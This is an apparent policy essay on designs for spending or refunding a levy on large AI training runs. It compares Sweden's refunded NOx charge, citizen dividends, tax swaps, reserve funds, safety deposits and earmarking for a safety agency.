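A refunded levy returns its proceeds to the payers as a group by a fixed formula, so the treasury keeps nothing. Sweden has run one since 1992 on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases from burning fuel that damage lungs and acidify lakes. Power stations, paper mills and other large plants pay for each kilogram they emit, and the money goes back to them in proportion to the useful energy they produce.

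Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2010), in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*, explain that the design began as the answer to a practical problem. Continuous monitoring was too expensive for small plants, and a tax on large plants alone would have put them at a disadvantage. Refunding avoided that, and it softened industry's resistance enough for parliament to set a high charge. For each plant:

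net payment = t × e − (q / Q) × t × E

Here *t* is the charge per kilogram, *e* is the plant's emissions and *q* is its energy output. *E* and *Q* are the totals for all the plants.

In 2024 plants owed 573 million kronor under Sweden's nitrogen oxide charge and got back 561 million, according to *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), a report by the country's environmental protection agency, Naturvårdsverket. The agency kept 11 million for administration. Plants were charged 50 kronor per kilogram of nitrogen oxides emitted and refunded 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour produced. A boiler that produced 100,000 megawatt-hours therefore received 861,000 kronor. If it emitted 0.1 kilograms per megawatt-hour, it paid 500,000 kronor and gained 361,000. If it emitted 0.3 kilograms, it paid 1.5 million and lost 639,000. Of the 415 boilers and other units in the scheme, 113 gained and 302 paid more than they got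 back.

Emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in the first three years and by half between 1992 and 2007. Sweden had already set emission limits for individual plants in 1988, but most plants went well below them after the charge began, so the limits alone can't explain the fall. Emissions fell partly because of the monitoring. About a third of the early reductions cost little or nothing, because operators who could see their emissions for the first time adjusted the way they burned fuel.

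Total emissions, however, stayed at around 15,000 tonnes a year up to 2007 while the plants' energy output rose by 77%, partly because the scheme expanded to cover smaller plants. Naturvårdsverket also reports that progress in cutting emissions per unit of energy has stalled since the 2010s. The charge made Swedish energy cleaner without making Sweden produce less of it, which was what parliament wanted, whereas a levy on the largest training runs would be meant to hold them back.

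### Refunding a compute levy

Suppose three developers owe $50 million, $30 million and $20 million under a compute levy, and the law splits the $100 million equally between them.

| Developer | Pays | Gets back | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 million | $33.3 million | loses $16.7 million |
| B | $30 million | $33.3 million | gains $3.3 million |
| C | $20 million | $33.3 million | gains $13.3 million |

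The state keeps none of the money from the levy, so no public budget loses revenue if a regulator forbids A's training run.

The refund weakens the incentive to train less but doesn't remove it. When A adds enough training to owe another dollar, it gets a third of that dollar back. Sweden refunds its charge in proportion to each plant's share of output, and *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience* (Sterner and Höglund-Isaksson, 2006) finds that the incentive is essentially that of a tax as long as there are many producers. By 2008, no owner had produced more than 12% of the energy in the Swedish scheme, so every owner faced at least 88% of the charge. With only three developers, each faces 67%. The government could correct this by charging $1.50 per 10¹⁸ FLOP to get the effect of $1, and the higher rate is easier to defend when the government can't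 be accused of wanting the money.

But B and C now depend on A's tax payments. If A stops training but still qualifies for its share, the pot falls to $50 million and each developer gets $16.7 million. B goes from gaining $3.3 million to losing $13.3 million, and C from gaining $13.3 million to losing $3.3 million. They might still be glad to see a rival held back, because for companies of this size the competitive advantage would probably be worth far more than the refund.

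Copying Sweden's refund formula would be a mistake. The obvious measure of an AI developer's output is sales, and if A also had 60% of the three companies' sales, it would pay $50 million and get back $60 million. The levy would then reward the company that trained the most. A refund for each point on a capability test would be worse, because it would pay developers to get more capability out of each FLOP. That would subsidise better algorithms, which the levy already fails to tax. If the levy had a flat rate, a refund in proportion to training FLOP would give each developer back exactly what it had paid.

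A refund tied to output lowers the cost of producing one more unit, so companies produce more than they would under an ordinary tax. *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments* (Sterner and Höglund, 2000) estimates that an ordinary tax at the Swedish rate would have cut energy output by only 2–3%, so this problem was minor in Sweden. Hagem, Hoel and Sterner find a similar bias when the refund depends on what companies spend on cutting emissions. Under both designs, companies put too much effort into cleaner technology and too little into producing less.

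A levy can keep its refund but change the formula. Heimvik and Amundsen's *Refunded NOx-Emission Payments Scheme* (2024) compares two refund rules and finds that one can match the results of the best possible tax that pays no refunds. A compute levy has at least three candidate formulas, all with problems.

Equal shares don't reward training, but a company could collect more than one share by splitting into affiliates, and a tiny firm could call itself a developer to collect one. The law would therefore have to count affiliates together, as with the rising schedule, and set a minimum size. The refund could also help a small company that is short of cash catch up with the leaders.

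Shares based on past training, say each company's FLOP in 2026, would leave the full incentive in place because nothing a developer does now can change its share. But they would reward the companies that trained the most before the law passed. If developers expected the government to update the base year, they would also have a reason to train more in the meantime.

The most attractive option is probably to share the money only among developers that pass an outside safety audit. If A, B and C all passed, each would get $33.3 million. If only A failed, it would lose that share, and B and C would get $50 million each, a gain of $16.7 million. That would give two companies with real expertise a reason to point out problems the auditors had missed, but also a reason to exaggerate. The law would have to specify where the money goes if all three fail, since a treasury that received it would again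 have a stake in the revenue.

Refunds based on safety spending look similar but would be easier to abuse, because a company could relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. Refunding only payments to outside testers would limit this.

Any refund that depends on doing better than rivals also discourages firms from sharing improvements. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner point out that a plant is less willing to share a method for cutting emissions because sharing it reduces the plant's own refund. A developer that found a better way to make models safe should publish it, and the refund should not reward it for keeping the method secret. A pass-or-fail audit with a fixed standard would discourage sharing less than a ranking would, although a developer would still get a larger share of the refund if its rivals failed.

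### Do the winners defend a refunded levy?

In the example, C has a reason to want a higher rate. If the levy doubled and nobody trained less, C's gain would rise from $13.3 million to $26.7 million. Fredriksson and Sterner (2005) likewise argue in *The political economy of refunded emissions payment* that companies that pollute less than average can gain from a refunded charge, so they may lobby for a higher one.

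Sweden offers some support. The government inquiry *Brännheta skatter* (2017) examined whether to turn the refunded NOx charge into an ordinary tax. It concluded that a tax would cut emissions more effectively, because companies would also have a reason to produce less, but it left the decision to politicians. The energy industry's expert on the inquiry disagreed in *Särskilt yttrande av experten Erik Thornström* (2017), which defended the charge and suggested raising it from 50 to 60 kronor. Power and heating plants are net winners from the scheme, and in 2024 they received about 35 million kronor more than they paid. Paper and pulp mills, the largest losers, paid about 43 million more than they received.

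It is unusual for an industry group to ask for a higher environmental charge, but Thornström was choosing between a charge with refunds and a tax without them. The group might have been less enthusiastic if the alternative had been no charge at all.

Thornström also mentions that Denmark cut its NOx tax from 25 kroner a kilogram to 5 in July 2016. It did so even though its treasury kept the revenue, while Sweden left its charge at 50 kronor. Two countries are too few to settle the question, and inflation has cut the real value of the Swedish charge by more than a quarter since its last increase in 2008. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that a levy needs to fund a treasury to survive.

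Even if a charge is refunded, a treasury may later want to keep some of the money. In *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift*, Naturvårdsverket proposed refunding 60% of the NOx charge instead of all of it, and extending the charge to more boilers in the paper industry. The state would collect about 389 million kronor a year. The agency's reasons were environmental, since it thought the refund weakened incentives and subsidised burning fuel, but a finance ministry could support the same change for the revenue. According to the agency's accounts, the plants still got almost all the money back in 2024.

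Returning the money to industry may not cut emissions if the charge is weak. France introduced its own NOx charge in 1990 and reserved the proceeds for pollution-control subsidies. Worries about competitiveness kept the rate at about 1% of Sweden's, and France did not require continuous monitoring. Researchers found no measurable effect on emissions.

### Paying every citizen

A government could instead divide the proceeds equally among its citizens. The treasury would again have no stake in the revenue, but millions of voters would.

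The payment would at first be too small to notice. If the levy raised $2 billion in its first year and doubled every year, as in the earlier example, each of about 340 million Americans would get $6 in the first year, $47 in the fourth and $376 in the seventh, or about $1,500 for a family of four. A regulator who then halted the largest training runs would be taking $1,500 a year from that family, which politicians find harder than depriving a finance ministry of revenue.

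Alaska has the longest experience with such a payment. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral income into a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed spending some of the earnings on government. When oil prices were low in 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the cut, and in 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising larger payments. The legislature has since drawn on the fund every year to pay for public services, so the budget and the dividend now compete for the same earnings.

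Alaska's dividend created the kind of defenders a levy would need, but they defended the payment. It's hard to tell whether the dividend also made Alaskans more supportive of oil drilling, because oil provides so many jobs in the state and has paid for so much of its government. The dividend comes from worldwide investments, so a fall in drilling this year barely changes next year's payment. A compute dividend paid directly from the levy would fall with the levy's revenue.

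Returning carbon tax revenue to the public had limited effects on support for the tax in Canada and Switzerland, according to Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support*. Switzerland returns about two thirds of its levy to the public and businesses, and residents receive their share as a discount on health insurance premiums, with a yearly notice. Canada sent households quarterly payments. When researchers told people the true size of their rebates, support rose modestly in Switzerland and may have fallen in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. Mildenberger and colleagues conclude that people's views of the rebates depended more on party loyalty than on their finances.

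Canada's consumer carbon charge ended in 2025 after a campaign to "axe the tax", although the money went back to the public, as DW's *How not to sell a climate policy* (2025) recounts. *From Rebate to Rate Cut* (Dahir and Shiell, 2025) reports that many households had received more than they paid, and finds that low-income households lost out when an income tax cut followed the rebate. The people who stood to lose money from repeal did not prevent it.

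Canadians saw the carbon charge whenever they bought petrol, but voters would see only the payment from a compute levy. That would make a compute dividend easier to defend than Canada's rebate, but also more likely to turn voters against limits on training.

### British Columbia's tax swap

A government can also use the levy's revenue to cut other taxes, as British Columbia did with the carbon tax it introduced in 2008. The law required the finance minister to set out tax cuts and credits that offset the revenue, and the province began by lowering its general corporate tax rate from 12% to 11%, according to *The NDP's carbon tax increase puts B.C. on a very different path* in Maclean's.

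A swap like this gives the treasury a stake in the levy's revenue, even though it looks neutral. Suppose a compute levy raises $10 billion and the government cuts income tax by $10 billion. If a cap on training then reduces the levy's revenue to $4 billion, the income tax cut remains and the budget is $6 billion short. A tax credit set anew each year from money already collected would avoid this shortfall.

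The promise of neutrality lasted nine years. In September 2017 a new government raised the corporate rate back to 12% and ended the requirement, saying that carbon tax revenue could then "support families and fund green initiatives" (B.C. government (2017)). To end the requirement, the government only had to repeal Part 2 of the Carbon Tax Act, which contained the reporting duty and the requirement for offsetting measures (McCarthy Tétrault's *Changing Tack* (2017)). It also scheduled the tax to rise from $30 a tonne to $50, in steps of $5 a year. The government gained access to the money and strengthened its climate policy at the same time, as the simple model predicts when the rate is below the revenue-maximising one.

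British Columbia ended its consumer carbon tax on 1 April 2025 by setting the rate to zero. The federal government was dropping its own consumer charge the same day, and the premier, David Eby, said British Columbia could not be the only province with a significant carbon tax, according to The Tyee's *BC Kills Toxic Consumer Carbon Tax* (2025). The finance minister called the tax "too politically divisive". Repeal cost the budget an estimated $1.99 billion in the coming year, net of savings from cancelling the related tax credit, and the province had to restructure programmes that the tax had funded (B.C. government, 2025).

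British Columbia ended its consumer carbon tax even though nearly $2 billion in revenue was at stake. The federal charge returned its money to households and ended on the same day, so the provincial tax might not have lasted longer even if the province had kept its promise of revenue neutrality. British Columbia kept its carbon price for large industrial emitters, which suggests that a charge on companies can outlast one that voters pay directly.

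Tax cuts did not protect Australia's national carbon price, which began in 2012 after parties on both the left and the right had blocked an earlier attempt (Carnegie Endowment (2025)). The government cut income tax and raised pensions to compensate households. A new government repealed the carbon price in 2014 and let people keep most of the compensation. Voters had no reason to defend the carbon price once a party offered them the benefits without it.

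### Saving the money or repaying debt

Norway's government puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, rather than spending it in the year it is earned. Under a rule adopted in 2001, the government may over time spend only the fund's expected real return, which it first estimated at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017.

If the rule were applied to the levy that doubles every year, the fund would hold $30 billion after four years, leaving aside investment gains, and the government could spend $900 million a year. If a regulator then halted all training in the fifth year, a government that had planned to spend the levy as it arrived would be $32 billion short. A government with the fund could keep spending $900 million a year and would miss out on a $960 million increase.

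The fund makes the loss of revenue less urgent, but the state still loses the same amount, and a patient finance minister would care about that. Norway has kept offering oil companies new areas to explore. Withdrawals from the fund now pay for at least a fifth of government spending, so the country's budget depends heavily on world stock markets instead of this year's oil revenue.

A fund for a compute levy would need a rule that Norway's lacks, a ban on owning AI shares. Norway's fund invests widely, and its largest holdings include Nvidia. If a compute fund owned AI shares, a limit on training would cut both its income and the value of its savings. Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would have this problem from the start. According to Faivre and Cen, it would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock to a public fund. The public would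 then have the same interest in those companies' growth as a government that owned part of Nvidia.

Repaying debt is simpler. At an interest rate of 4%, paying off $16 billion saves the government $640 million a year, whatever happens to AI training afterwards. A later government could borrow again, but it would have no fund to raid, unlike the Singapore government that raided the opium replacement fund. Few people would campaign to defend a levy that repaid debt.

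### Deposits that go back to careful developers

The government could usually avoid raising revenue by taking a deposit from a developer before a large training run and returning it once the developer passes safety checks. Sterner and Höglund describe a related idea, a presumptive tax, under which officials assume that a company pollutes unless it proves otherwise. Putting the burden of proof on the company suits AI because developers know far more about their models than officials do.

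Suppose a run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires a deposit of $1 billion for a year. The state holds the deposit in trust and pays 4% interest, but the developer could have earned 8% on the money, so the deposit costs the developer $40 million. A careful developer with a 1-in-50 chance of failing the checks also expects to lose $20 million, for a total of $60 million. A careless one with a 1-in-10 chance expects to lose $100 million, for a total of $140 million. Under an ordinary levy of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, both would owe $1 billion.

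The treasury gains nothing when developers train more and pass, but it would gain if they failed. The studies of traffic fines suggest that officials who keep the money may become too eager to find failures. Sending forfeited deposits to a fixed use outside the government's budget, such as compensation for people the model harmed, would reduce that temptation. The law should also return the interest on the deposit to the developer, because otherwise each training run of this size would bring the treasury $40 million a year.

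A deposit scheme can fail if the government accepts promises instead of money. Since 1977, US federal law has required coal mining companies to guarantee that money will be available to restore the land, usually by posting a bond. Some states accepted promises from large companies instead, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. AI developers would ask for the same treatment, and a government that wanted them to invest might agree.

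A deposit works less well for AI because a model's safety is harder to check than a restored hillside. A model might pass every test and cause harm two years after the developer got its money back. With $1 billion at stake, developers would also press for easier tests and train their models to pass them. No deposit would cover the cost of a catastrophe. Deposits therefore reward careful conduct that auditors can check, but do much less about dangers that nobody knows how to test for.

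### Money for schools, and money for safety agencies

Earmarking legally reserves a tax's revenue for a stated purpose. Legislators like it because voters like knowing what they are paying for, but money is fungible, meaning one dollar can replace another. Suppose a state spends $10 billion on schools and earmarks $1 billion of lottery profits for them. If the legislature then cuts the schools' ordinary funding by $400 million, the schools gain only $600 million, even though every lottery dollar goes to them as promised.

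Researchers disagree about how much earmarked lottery money replaces other school funding. Thomas Garrett's *Earmarked Lottery Revenues for Education* (2001) found that lottery money had not raised school spending in Ohio. Evans and Zhang's *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures* (2007) compared states over time and found that an earmarked dollar raised school spending by more than half a dollar, and by more than an unearmarked lottery dollar did. Earmarking seems to raise school spending, but by less than the amount earmarked. The exact share is uncertain because nobody can observe what a state would have spent without its lottery.

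Earmarking also gives the recipients a reason to want the activity that funds them to grow. Schools that receive lottery money have a reason to protect ticket sales, as Australian charities do with the gambling machines that help fund them. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. Its beneficiaries could gain a similar interest in AI growth if the contributions rose and fell with the firms' use of compute.

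The most awkward recipient would be the agency that decides which training runs are safe. Suppose it gets 10% of a levy that raises $2 billion a year, or $200 million. Refusing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost the agency $100 million, half its budget. Even without corruption, a director who must dismiss half the staff after a refusal will want to be very sure before refusing. Britain's gambling levy also makes clinics depend on revenue from the activity whose harms they treat, but the clinics don't decide who may gamble.

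Sweden handles this well by letting its environmental agency, Naturvårdsverket, deduct its administrative costs from the NOx charge before refunding the rest. The agency's income therefore depends on what the work costs, and if emissions halved, it could still take the same 11 million kronor. An AI safety agency could likewise receive a fixed $200 million, with a reserve of three years' funding to draw on if the levy raised less. The agency's own decisions would then not reduce its budget, although the legislature could still cut it, as it can with any agency.

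### Who would be left to defend it?

The Dutch government plans to abolish its levy on industrial carbon emissions because of concern about Dutch companies' competitiveness. Industry had a clear reason to campaign against the levy, and the treasury had very little to lose by agreeing, because the levy brings in almost nothing. It covers about 250 companies, which receive allowances that exempt most of their emissions, and it raised no net revenue until 2025, according to NL Times' *Industrial CO₂ tax brings in money for Dutch state* (2026). For that year the companies had allowances for 39.4 million tonnes and emitted 41.1 million, and the Dutch regulator expected them to pay between €37 million and €97 million in total.

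A compute levy would have few payers, and they would be even harder to resist. The table compares the options, assuming each works as designed.

| Use of the money | What the treasury gains when training grows | Who else loses if training falls | Who would defend the levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal refunds to developers | Nothing | Developers that train less than average | The same developers, against the largest ones |
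| Refunds to developers that pass an audit | Nothing | Developers that pass and train little | Careful developers and auditors |
| Equal payments to citizens | Nothing | Every voter | Voters, once the payments are large |
| Permanent cuts in other taxes | The whole levy, because the cuts remain | Taxpayers, if other taxes rise again | Few people, if they can keep the cuts after repeal |
| A reserve fund | The whole levy, but it can spend only the return | Future taxpayers | Finance officials |
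| Debt repayment | Lower interest costs | Future taxpayers | Finance officials |
| Deposits returned after safety checks | Nothing, if it doesn't keep the interest | Almost nobody | Auditors, and perhaps careful developers |
| A fixed budget for a safety agency | Nothing from the agency's share | Nobody, while the reserve lasts | The agency and the researchers it funds |
| A percentage for a safety agency | Nothing from the agency's share | The agency | The agency, which would also need training to grow |

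A tax whose revenue benefits nobody doesn't give anyone a reason to resist limits on training, but it may also have no defenders when developers ask for its repeal. Most uses of the revenue that would create defenders would also give those defenders a reason to want more training.

A recipient's interest in keeping the levy can be separated, to some extent, from an interest in more training. The recipient could get a fixed sum for as long as the levy is in force, whatever the levy raises. It would then lose the whole payment if the levy were repealed, but nothing if training fell. Paying every American $25 a year this way would take $8.5 billion annually, so a reserve of $30 billion would last about three and a half years if training stopped completely. Paying independent testing laboratories $200 million a year would cost far less. The laboratories might also defend the levy better, since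 a laboratory facing closure will lobby harder than a household facing the loss of $25.

The Australian repeal shows the weakness of this arrangement. A government that wanted to please developers could abolish the levy and promise to keep paying the recipients from general revenue. That promise would be easier to make for $200 million than for $8.5 billion, so smaller payments protect the levy less.
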